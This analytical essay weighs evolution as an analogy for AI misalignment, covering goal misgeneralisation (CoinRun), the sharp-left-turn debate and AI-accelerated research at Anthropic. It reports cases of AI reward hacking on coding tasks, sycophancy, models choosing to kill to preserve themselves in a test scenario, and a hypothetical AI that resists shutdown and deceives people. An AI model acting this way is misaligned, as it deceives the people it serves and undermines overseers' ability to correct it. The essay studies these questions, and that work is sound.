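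This shows how a mismatch could survive training, but not why training would produce the network with the wrong objective in the first place. Hubinger and colleagues offer several reasons why it would.

There are three reasons why selecting for one objective, such as reproductive fitness, can produce a desire for something else. First, if the training examples fit many objectives equally well, far more of those objectives will be wrong than right. Second, pursuing fitness directly takes more computation. A child who cared only about fitness would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can skip the calculation. Third, early humans had no way of discovering that DNA existed, so a brain that wanted to spread its DNA would have needed an inborn theory of genetics. Food and pain are directly connected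 to the senses, so genes can specify a liking for food much more easily.

These reasons apply to AI to different degrees. Ambiguity arises wherever the training examples do not distinguish the intended goal from a substitute. Saving computation could matter to any system with limited resources, and Hubinger and colleagues expect the pressure to save it to grow in more complex environments. Lack of information is much less of a problem for a language model, because the text it learns from describes in great detail what people value. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that biology seems to differ from machine learning here. In a footnote, they call their comparison with evolution an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and say they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

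In an AI equivalent of junk food, a cleaning robot learns the goal of getting dust into its vacuum cleaner. During training, the easiest way to do this is to clean the floor. After deployment, the robot comes across a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. Its goal has not changed, but vacuuming soil achieves it better than cleaning the floor does.

### How far have people departed from fitness?

Critics often object that people care about having children and that the human population has grown enormously. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares responds with a modest claim, that people regularly give up some fitness for other things they value, and a stronger one, that if an AI's goals included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

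He supports the modest claim with thought experiments. Suppose someone offered to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that was better at choosing safe, fertile places to live. A creature that wanted only fitness would accept, but most people would not. Similarly, few loving parents would think almost everything of value had been lost if their children somehow moved to bodies without genomes. The modest claim is also familiar in biology. A reader of the essay pointed out that, since the late 1980s, evolutionary psychologists have described animals as having many specific adaptations for things like food and mates, instead of a general drive to maximise fitness.

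The stronger claim depends on the extra premise that a powerful optimiser pushes things to extremes, where small differences between goals become large. Human history supports this only to a limited extent. Birth rates have fallen in many countries, but only recently, and the industrial civilisation people built while pursuing other desires also greatly increased the population. Whether people have done badly in terms of fitness depends on the period and on the alternative they are compared with.

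Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI risk, objects to using fitness as the standard. He argues that fitness measures what selection has favoured and was never its target. Suppose that 60% of pale moths survive on clean bark but only 40% of dark ones, so selection favours pale moths. If soot then blackens the trees and reverses these rates, selection favours dark moths. One can say that selection was "optimising fitness" all along, but the moths were under pressure for one colour and then for the other. A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, makes a similar point with cows. We say that farmers breed cows for milk, although we could equally say that they breed them for fitness, since cows that give more milk get to reproduce. In the sense that farmers breed cows for milk, nature selected humans for mating, hunting, finding allies and avoiding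 disease, and humans still want to do most of these things.

Sotala accepts a weak version of the evolution argument. A drive can persist after its original effect has disappeared, so an AI trained to do something in one setting may not do it in another. He rejects the inference that an AI's behaviour will probably become unrecognisable, because if selection had no single constant target, modern life cannot be a dramatic departure from one.

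One defender replied that a shifting target is also common in machine learning. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, learned partly by playing against other versions of itself. A tactic that beats weak opponents earns reward early in training, but not once opponents learn to defend against it. The best tactics change while the criterion is still winning, just as the best colour for a moth changes while the criterion is still survival and reproduction. Sotala answered that selection can favour exactly opposite traits. Bacteria sometimes do better by producing a toxin and sometimes by not producing it, and he compared this to rewarding AlphaGo first for winning and later for losing.

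The defender's argument is more convincing, because the number of descendants measures success throughout the bacteria example, just as winning does in Go. A changing environment is therefore no reason to reject the comparison. But AlphaGo fits the defender's case poorly, because its training shaped it directly towards winning, while Sotala points out that no human brain ever had surviving offspring as its only explicit goal. If developers can train a system on one explicit goal from the beginning, the mismatch between human desires and reproductive fitness is a poor guide to the result.

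The defender had a more effective answer to the claim that old drives lead to familiar behaviour. Some drives, such as the one that keeps us breathing, almost fully determine what we do. Others, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, can be satisfied in many ways. For almost all of history nobody could try to eradicate a disease, but people eventually wiped out smallpox with vaccines and international organisations, without first evolving a new desire. An AI with open-ended drives could likewise change its behaviour abruptly when new actions became possible. However, the smallpox campaign gave people more of what they had always wanted, so the example is no reason to expect an AI's drives to be bad.

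### Two training runs

Quintin Pope objects to treating the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he points out that no one alive today learned anything on the ancient savannah. A modern brain learns throughout life from modern food, schools and media, through both inborn rewards and errors in its own predictions. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore like two untrained copies of one system that developers then train on different data. Differences in the copies' behavior would be unsurprising, and would tell us little about how a single trained system behaves when its surroundings change, which is the relevant question for the argument about AI.

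Some new options do appear partway through a person's life. When the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, women who had grown up without it began to use it. This is closer to the case of a trained system in a new situation, but it still supports Pope's argument. The women's desires came from what their own brains had found rewarding, and the pill helped them act on those desires. Their behaviour was consistent with what they had learned in their lifetimes, but not with reproductive fitness, the criterion of evolution, a much slower process that had never trained their brains directly. Pope regards the wide gap between human values and fitness as an easily predicted result of this two-level arrangement, which AI developers do not normally use.

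His objection rules out human history as an example of one system failing after deployment, but it does not show that AI systems will avoid such failures. A released language model does face new situations with what it learned earlier, because its parameters normally stay fixed. Only evidence about AI can show how well that works.

### Does direct training prevent the mismatch?

Barnett and colleagues, who run the company Mechanize, think that direct training should work well. They argue that a brain's quirks are hard to predict from fitness because selection shapes the brain only through its genes, and that we can learn little from this about a network that developers train directly on data they have chosen. They give upbringing as an example of direct training. If someone grows up in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest, you can very reliably predict that they will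 condemn it too.

The example is persuasive, but it describes someone who stays in the conditions she was raised in, while the argument about AI concerns a change of conditions. Suppose she moves to a city where her friends have mortgages, or a lender offers her a loan with a large fixed fee and no interest. Her response will depend on whether she learned to oppose harming debtors, charging interest, or doing what her neighbours disapprove of. Her upbringing may never have separated these, just as the training mazes never separated doors from red things. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares add that people differ greatly in their values, and that an engineer who wanted a repeatable result would see this variety as a bad sign.

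The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* makes a better version of the objection, based on the amount of feedback. Selection acted only on which genes spread, so many different drives would have served equally well. Developers can supply as much guidance as they like. Pretraining fits a network to billions of examples, which leaves a much narrower range of networks that succeed. The pessimist replies that developers then immediately apply reinforcement learning, which provides less feedback. The optimist answers that this stage only steers the model lightly, often with a penalty for outputs that the pretrained model would almost never produce. That answer suited language models that gained nearly all their abilities from pretraining, but it covers less of current practice, which relies more on the later stages.

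Another critic argues that selection may have had no way to make humans want reproductive fitness itself. Genes would have had to specify a brain that reliably develops one highly abstract desire in any environment, and perhaps no genome of reasonable size can do this. Training adjusts connections directly, and some arrangement of a brain's connections surely has the right goal. Selection's failure is therefore weak evidence that training will fail.

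The two sides also disagree about how surprising human desires were. Barnett and colleagues report that the book compares predicting a trained AI's behaviour to predicting that humans would come to enjoy ice cream. The optimist in the dialogue thinks aliens who studied our ancestors could have guessed that civilised humans would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than genes. Both can be right, since the aliens might have foreseen a love of sweet things without foreseeing ice cream. But the optimist's claim matters more for AI safety. If people can predict a learner's general desires from what its training rewarded, they can look for the harmful ones in advance, even if the details surprise them.

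### Honesty and the small genome

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the differences between gradient descent and natural selection make the outlook worse. In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement on evolved species, they trace some people's honesty to the advantage our ancestors gained from being seen as good friends. Those ancestors had to look honest long before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe. Because the genome had so little room, the simplest way to produce someone who usually looked honest was to produce someone who cared about honesty. A network with room for many separate patterns could sound honest in many situations without any general concern for the truth.

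Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar account of sympathy. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and because human brains work much alike, each person could use their own brain as a model of other people's. They suggest that this is why we wince when a rock falls on someone else's toe. An AI starts without a humanlike brain to use as a model, so it has to learn about people from scratch. Yudkowsky and Soares call their account of sympathy a guess and expect the real story to be more complicated. They also point out that most animals are not kind in the way people can be. Lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs.

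This reply has two uses, and only one depends on evolution. Someone might argue that AI will turn out decent because evolution produced decent people. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that human decency depended on a small genome and on brains that resembled each other, and that AI training has neither. They need the biology in this case to show where the comparison fails.

The same reply can also be read as a prediction that trained models will lack real honesty. This prediction assumes that training neural networks on honest-sounding answers produces a collection of separate habits instead of one general disposition. Researchers could test this by training a model to be honest about some subjects and then checking how it behaves on unrelated ones, especially where a lie would earn a better score. Interpreting the result would not require any assumptions about human evolution. Yudkowsky and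 Soares also argue, without relying on biology, that a model need not become friendly to imitate friendly people, just as it does not have to become drunk to predict what drunk people will say.

Their point about the small genome also weakens part of the original argument, because the genome's size helps to explain why humans acquired a taste for food instead of a desire for fitness. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that having to encode a brain's design in limited DNA may favour compact, general planners over long lists of specific rules, and they note that deep learning has no such limit. If gradient descent can store many separate patterns, it is under less pressure to produce either a simple substitute goal or a planner that pursues one. Defenders can still hold both positions, but they then have to base the fitness argument on ambiguous training data or on the amount of computation required,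 both of which can be studied in machines.

### What happened in CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe the best-known experiment on the ambiguity problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for the coin. They trained a network on 100,000 computer-generated levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place.

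The network still avoided obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It kept its skills on the new levels but not its apparent goal. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from the more ordinary failure in which a system stops doing anything sensible.

To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right, researchers let it pass through the wall at the end of a level. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to those values. Two parts of the same network had therefore learned different substitutes for the same reward.

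Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test on 50,000 new levels and compared their trained agent with a crude program that randomly alternated between moving right, jumping right and dropping right. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. The random program got it in 55.50 per cent, because a character crossing the level often runs into the coin by accident. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters could account for the difference of 3.63 percentage points. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay behind it.

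Small changes in training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading the coins over the last 20 per cent of each level was enough for their agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

Armstrong and colleagues kept the original training levels and tried to correct the agent afterwards. Their proprietary method let the agent explore 50 of the new levels without reward, then produced two guesses about what the reward had been for. A person only had to choose between them. After further training on the chosen guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. An agent that pursued the average of both guesses, with no human choice, got it in 65.42 per cent.

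Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then widened the region where the cheese could appear. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless. This is the closest of their results to the human case, because the agent kept pursuing a means to reward after that means had stopped being useful.

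These experiments avoid the main objections to the evolution argument because gradient descent acted directly on the network that chose the moves, and the same network was then tested without further learning. So direct training does not guarantee the intended goal, even with a perfectly accurate reward. The experiments also support part of Barnett and colleagues' claim, because the agent's behaviour followed closely from its training data and changed when the data changed. But the data were consistent with more than one goal, and the researchers could fix this easily because they already knew which goal was wrong.

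Langosco and colleagues designed most of their video game's training levels so that the substitute goal always worked, and they say their results do not demonstrate an inner optimiser. The agent may only have learned a robust habit of moving right. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on an AI that understands its situation and finds new ways to pursue the wrong goal.

### From video games to language models

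For language models, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a list of incidents from their online material, and Barnett and colleagues reproduce that list. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves.

Not all of these failures are of the same kind as the CoinRun agent's. Langosco and colleagues distinguish misgeneralisation from badly chosen rewards. A system that exploits a flawed reward scores highly on it, whereas the CoinRun agent scored poorly. Cheating may well have scored highly when Claude learned to write code, which would make it a case of reward hacking. Users may also have rated flattery highly, so in both cases the model could have learned what its training rewarded.

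The self-preservation scenario is the strongest item on the list, because it is hard to believe that any developer rewarded a model for choosing to kill someone. It shows that models can act in ways their makers would reject, but not what the models had learned instead. Their behaviour in an invented scenario might come from a lasting goal of survival, from imitation of human characters, or from details of the prompt. Langosco and colleagues knew the reward, moved one object and measured the result, but an outsider can't run an equivalent test on a commercial model whose training data and rewards are private.

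Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that millions of people use AI models every day in situations absent from the training data, often with new tools, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. This is evidence that friendly behaviour extends beyond the training examples. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies repeatedly trained the models to sound friendly, so friendly words reveal little about the motives behind them. But their answer applies more to words than to actions, and people can observe much more when a model works through a long task with tools than when it claims to be helpful.

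### What evolution still adds

CoinRun now provides an example of gradient descent producing a capable system with the wrong goal, and the cause of the failure is known. Evolution adds the example of humans, who are generally intelligent and understand the criterion that shaped them but do not adopt it. People have known about genes for more than a century, but this knowledge does not make them want to spread their genes as widely as possible.

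The CoinRun agent cannot provide such an example, because it never knew what its designers wanted. A language model can explain its developers' intentions in detail, but the human case is good evidence that even a very intelligent model would not adopt those intentions simply because it understands them. Pope and the Mechanize writers can reply that nothing in a person's life rewards fitness as such, while developers do reward the behaviour they want. This reply is reassuring only to the extent that the rewards distinguish the intended behaviour from its substitutes, as they did in CoinRun when a few coins were placed at random.

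## The human jump in capability

Writers on AI risk also use human evolution to forecast how suddenly AI will improve. Our ancestors' brains changed slowly over millions of years, and for most of that time their tools improved slowly too. Then, in a period too short for much biological change, people began farming, built cities and flew to the Moon.

Nate Soares draws on this history in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) to predict that some team will eventually train an AI whose skills extend far beyond its training, so that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world. It would not need special training for its greatest feats, just as humans reached the Moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineering. Soares also predicts that the methods that had kept the AI safe will stop working at the same time. Writers on AI risk call this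 combination the "sharp left turn".

He illustrates it with an imaginary company that trains an AI in video games. The AI follows instructions in plain English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and doesn't strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, so the company decides alignment was easy. After the turn, the AI keeps the reasoning skills it learned but starts trying to avoid shutdown and deceives people when that helps.

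Soares thinks skills last better than good behaviour because systems learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many kinds of training. Those lessons share a simple logical structure, like the rules of arithmetic. But a system can think accurately while pursuing almost any goal, so no similar pressure moves its goals towards the ones people intended, and almost any goal gives it a reason to stay switched on. As evidence, he again cites humans, who did not start pursuing reproductive fitness when they came to understand it.

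One reader objected that even if accurate thinking and the consistent pursuit of goals have the same underlying structure, an AI might become a superb scientist long before it becomes consistent enough to resist its makers. The reader imagined someone before the industrial revolution who reasoned that because matter and energy are fundamentally the same, people with plenty of energy would soon create plenty of matter. The premise is true, but creating a person's weight of matter takes far more energy than people can generate.

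The forecast is also hard to test in advance. Soares does not count a language model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against the forecast, and he admits that sceptics will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could systems that pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he does not specify the levels.

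### How fast culture moves

Quintin Pope agrees that human abilities jumped, but he thinks culture explains the jump completely. In other animals, he argues, almost everything an individual learns dies with it. Humans began to pass some of their knowledge on, so each generation could build on the last. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he estimates how much difference this made, assuming that a brain makes two small changes, or updates, per second, that a generation lasts 20 years, and that culture keeps one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns:

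- Seconds in a generation: 20 × 365 × 24 × 60 × 60 ≈ 631 million
- Updates in one brain: 631 million × 2 ≈ 1.26 billion (Pope gives about 1.2 billion)
- Updates that culture keeps: 1.26 billion ÷ 10,000 ≈ 126,000

Evolution makes one update per generation, so culture moves roughly 100,000 times faster.

The length of a generation is a reasonable approximation, but the other inputs are guesses. Pope calls two updates a second conservative, and he simply assumes the share that culture keeps. He also assumes that one update in a brain adds at least as much useful information as one generation of selection. The share is the most uncertain number, so it is the natural one to vary:

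| Share of learning that culture keeps | Speed of culture compared with evolution |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 126,000 times |
| 1 in 10 million | 126 times |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.3 times |

Culture is faster than evolution unless it passes on less than about a billionth of what each generation learns, so Pope's conclusion holds even if his guess at that fraction is very wrong. But such a low threshold makes it harder to explain why only humans made the jump in capability. If young chimpanzees pick up even a ten-millionth of what their elders have learned, chimpanzee culture should change a hundred times faster than chimpanzees evolve. So either other animals pass on practically nothing, or a jump requires something besides passing on knowledge.

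### Why Pope thinks AI has no such reserve

On Pope's account, the human jump was so large because evolution had been wasting nearly all the learning that brains did. AI developers use most of their computing power on one big training run, rather than dividing it among millions of small models and deleting each one. Pope cites GPT-4, for which OpenAI predicted some aspects of performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. He doubts that OpenAI used as much computing power in total on tuning GPT-4's design as on the final run. One machine-learning method with two levels of optimisation used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner process than in the outer one, but later work got about the same performance with almost none of the inner computation.

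Developers train each new model from scratch, but recovering the work done on earlier models would help only a little, because each leading model uses far more computing power than the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest. By contrast, culture sped up human progress 100,000-fold, on Pope's figures.

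Pope argues that if we know what caused the human jump, and AI development lacks that cause, the jump is no reason to expect one in AI. He illustrates this with a story about engineers whose prototype cars have never exploded. They hear that cars from another company, EVO-Inc, sometimes did, and discover that insane space clowns ran the company and fitted armed landmines as hubcaps. The engineers can learn nothing about their own cars from those explosions. They may still need to prevent fires in a crash, but if they copied the lessons of EVO-Inc they would put armour between the driver and the wheels, which would not make the fuel tank any safer. Pope thinks people who cite evolution make the same mistake.

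His argument doesn't rule out other kinds of jump. One critic suggested that a new training run could produce much better abilities through an improved algorithm, without more computing power. Pope answered that his essay was about jumps with the same cause as the human one, and that he considers sudden gains from other sources more likely. This position is consistent, but it shows only that we can't use evolution to judge whether AI might improve suddenly.

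Another reader asked whether reasoning models, with their long chains of thought, now resemble fast learners inside a slow outer process. Someone else replied that developers can train a model on the reasoning itself, whereas natural selection cannot write what an animal saw into its genes. The model also begins each chain with everything it learned in earlier training, including a great deal about human values.

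### Does the jump count as evidence?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, answered Pope in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). He thinks Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, because the exact mechanism behind an earlier case rarely reappears in a new one. He also argues that if EVO-Inc, the maker of the exploding cars, had built the best cars in the world and dominated the market, its hubcaps would be a good reason to doubt that companies notice obvious dangers. Finally, he asks readers to imagine that civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and that people consciously tried to spread their genes. That would surely make us worry less about AI, he argues, so what actually happened should make us worry more.

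Pope replied that the human jump doesn't support Soares's theory that learning systems in general tend to make sharp left turns. An observation supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. Pope thinks the human jump would be just as likely if Soares's theory were false, because culture was enough to cause it.

Some made-up numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose someone gives Soares's theory a 20 per cent chance before looking at human history, and the theory makes the human jump certain. If the jump had a chance *q* of happening anyway, the updated probability is

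0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × *q*)

If *q* is 5 per cent, the probability rises to 83 per cent. If *q* is 100 per cent, which is close to Pope's view, it stays at 20 per cent. Someone who half believes Pope's explanation and sets *q* at 50 per cent gets 33 per cent.

Pope also denied that his standard is unusual. He wrote that most pairs of facts are unrelated, and that the dust on his pillow, for example, is not evidence about North Korea's nuclear programme. He considers the imaginary world of gradual progress almost impossible because it would contradict nearly everything he believes about how such processes gain abilities. Mowshowitz thought the pillow was a poor comparison, but he agreed that if the human jump was close to inevitable, people should discuss its causes instead of citing the jump. Pope therefore has the better argument about method, but his conclusion still depends on whether his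 explanation of human history is correct.

### Was it really culture?

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, argues against that explanation. Animals passed on what they had learned, or its effects, long before humans appeared. Parents teach their young, the young imitate them, and beavers leave dams to the next generation. In parts of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it, which Kulveit considers a lot of brainpower for copying. He finds it strange that, if passing on knowledge was so beneficial and so many ways of doing it had already evolved, nearly all the benefit came only with humans.

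One reader thought Kulveit was being too literal, arguing that a beaver's dam carries almost no information and that a monkey that copies an action does not learn why it works. The reader proposed revising Pope's claim to be that other animals cannot repeatedly improve on inherited knowledge. That version is more plausible, but Pope's calculation does not support it, because the calculation measures how much knowledge survives, not whether anyone improves it.

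Kulveit suggests that culture may have become an evolutionary process once ideas began to spread faster than they died out. Suppose 100 people know a technique, and each of them teaches it to an average of 0.9 people in the next generation. After 50 generations, the technique has almost certainly disappeared. If each teaches an average of 1.1 people instead, nearly 12,000 people know it by then. Brain changes that made people only slightly better at teaching could therefore have suddenly expanded what the species knew.

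He also imagines a world in which anyone who repeats a particular string of 128 bits can cast a powerful spell. Our ancestors might have been able to pass on far more than 128 bits and still have lacked the right ones. Kulveit argues only that nobody knows enough about the origins of culture to rule out something like this, and that if a lucky discovery could trigger the human jump, one might trigger a jump in AI too.

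Kulveit also disputes the claim about AI. If someone explains a new idea to GPT-4 and then opens a new chat, the model no longer has access to it. This loss looks a lot like the waste that Pope found in evolution. Developers can recover part of it by training later models on such conversations, but nobody has shown how much more they could gain from a model that kept learning. Pope's evidence about computing power during training does not address this possible gain.

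Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor guide to AI, but thinks Pope's account of culture is incomplete. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) argues that progress requires people to produce and share ideas, pick out the good ones, and keep building on those, and that Pope explains only the sharing. Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who would come out knowing more mathematics without any new data because they can tell which ideas make sense. He wrote that publicly available AI models could not yet make cumulative progress this way, so he expects a large change when they can, though probably not within a single training run.

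Byrnes thinks this also explains why safety might fail at the same time. As people discover things, they create new options for themselves, such as ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Experiments and logic still correct their mistaken beliefs in the new circumstances, but nothing similar corrects their goals. An AI that made its own discoveries would also face choices its developers had never considered. Developers can watch an AI closely and step in, whereas nobody supervised humanity, and Byrnes acknowledges that this difference is important.

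### AI that speeds up AI research

Pope named two ways AI progress could still become very fast. AI systems could seek out their own training data, for example by running and analysing biological experiments faster than human scientists do. He considered this the riskier of the two, because a model's values depend much more on its data than on its design. AI systems could also help with AI research, and he expected progress to accelerate sharply around the time they contributed more than humans did.

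He thought either would be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to manage, since researchers can experiment on existing systems. Mowshowitz was not reassured, because he expected research to go faster by orders of magnitude if an AI could do a human researcher's job, with many copies working in parallel at machine speed. He considered this "a sharp enough left turn". Pope answered that speed alone does not make a sharp left turn, because the term also implies that AI suddenly becomes more general and that existing alignment methods fail.

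AI systems now do a substantial part of this research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, measures AI's role in the company's own work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude worked at this level in 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

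These figures describe who does the work, and the effect on speed can be much smaller. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that people at Anthropic could not review code as fast as Claude produced it, an example of a rule called Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

For example, making 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster roughly doubles the overall speed. Making that 55 per cent infinitely fast would raise it to only 2.2 times the original.

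The best outside estimate of the overall effect comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on a combined index of tests are rising 1.9 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI. If the causes add up, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

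Anthropic's published estimates were somewhat lower. Anthropic gave 1.7 in the document it released with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR explained that its own figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the estimate in the Opus 5.5 system card, a similar document, was 1.5 or more, and that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

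There are good reasons to treat the doubling as provisional. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, but accepted that withholding them makes METR's work harder to check.

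These findings concern a different process from the human jump, as Pope had said they would, so they do not confirm his explanation of it. They do show that one of the routes he allowed is real. A doubling is also far smaller than the 100,000-fold change he calculated for culture, which fits his prediction of a less abrupt rise. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, so the sharp bend Pope expected when AI contributes more than people do may still be ahead. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in that conclusion.

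Soares's forecast is not confirmed either. His sharp left turn requires an AI to become capable in many new fields at once while the methods that kept it safe stop working, and an index of well-defined tasks cannot show either change. He wrote that he did not mean self-improvement, which he regarded as only one possible route to such a turn. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low, so some acceleration seems to have happened without the turn. AI agents carried out several serious hacks in 2026, but these would support Soares only if safety methods that had worked on weaker models failed on stronger ones because those models were more capable.

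To test this, Pope listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and suggested picking one of each at random and checking whether the advance makes the technique less effective. He expected some interference among the 88 pairs, but only of a kind that ordinary engineering could fix. The main exception was methods that depend on a network's internal structure. Mowshowitz objected that all these advances involved systems of similar ability, while Soares's warning is about much more capable ones. Researchers can partly answer this objection by repeating the tests on each new generation of models, but faster progress leaves them less time to do so. If METR's estimate is right, models at Anthropic now improve as much during a three-month test as they used to in six months.

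## Upbringing, breeding and competition as rival comparisons

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who criticise the evolution analogy, would instead compare training an AI with a person's upbringing. Other critics prefer a comparison with dog breeding. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection acts on AI systems themselves, because they compete to be used and copied. All of these proposals have to pass the test that critics set for the evolution analogy, which is that whatever produces the result in the familiar case must also be at work in AI.

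### How children come to value things

In 2022, Turner and Pope proposed that people acquire their values largely through reinforcement learning. They argued that genes cannot specify a brain circuit for a complicated idea such as honesty, because experience determines where in the brain that idea forms. Genes can specify simple reward circuits that respond to things like sugar on the tongue. When a toddler happens to drink juice, the reward strengthens the thoughts and movements just before it, such as looking at the cup and reaching for it. After enough repetitions, the sight of a cup makes the child want juice. Turner and Pope think that adult values, including moral ones, develop from many such learned tendencies.

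Training a language model resembles a person's upbringing in important ways. The brain and the network both learn by predicting what comes next and by reinforcement. This learning directly changes the brain or network that produces behavior, whereas natural selection changes genes. Upbringing also gives researchers billions of cases to study, while human evolution happened only once.

The main objection to the upbringing comparison is that children start with social drives that AI lacks. Babies enjoy attention, and most people feel bad when someone near them is in pain. If evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm and its rewards, as Steven Byrnes believes, these feelings are probably among the rewards. Parents rely on them. For example, telling a girl that she has hurt her brother works much better if his crying already upsets her. A child without that reaction may learn only how to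 avoid a scolding. This objection is much more serious than the general complaint that computers are not children, because it concerns the link between a kind upbringing and a kind adult.

There are billions of human upbringings to learn from, but nearly all of the people involved share the same drives. Comparing them can show how different upbringings affect a human brain, but not what a learner without human drives would come to value. The closest available case is people with psychopathy, who feel little sympathy for others, and some of them had caring parents.

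Defenders can answer that developers choose what to reward, which parents cannot do. One critic of Yudkowsky and Soares points out that human brains reward cruelty too. People can enjoy humiliating someone, and lying, stealing and violence sometimes feel good, so parents have to work against some of their children's inborn rewards. A developer could leave such rewards out. This is an advantage, but writing a reward for kindness is harder than leaving out one for cruelty, because developers mostly score what a model does, and a kind act can look exactly like a calculated one.

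Networks and people may also respond differently to similar lessons. When researchers trained language models to write insecure computer code without warning the user, some of the models began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A few bad lessons do not usually change a person's character that much. Reward shapes both people and networks, but what we know about children may be a poor guide to how broadly a particular lesson will change a network's behavior.

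### Selective breeding

The critic who raised the point about cruelty thinks breeding is in one respect a better comparison than upbringing, because breeders can choose which animals reproduce, while parents cannot choose what a child's brain finds rewarding. Developers are more like breeders, since they choose the text a model learns from and the behaviour they reward, and change the training if they dislike the results.

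On this view, it makes more sense to judge dogs by how well they get on with people, which is what people selected them for, than by how well they would spread their genes in any possible environment. The results are fairly encouraging. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and they respond to human faces by releasing oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and the exceptions are mostly breeds selected for aggression.

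The critic expects gradient descent to do better still, partly because it does not have to wait for useful mutations. A language model can also describe a good companion on request, whereas a dog's genes contain nothing like such a description. The critic thinks training can connect this knowledge to the model's behaviour. For example, developers have trained models to recognise when a distressed user holds an irrational belief and to guide the user gently back to reality.

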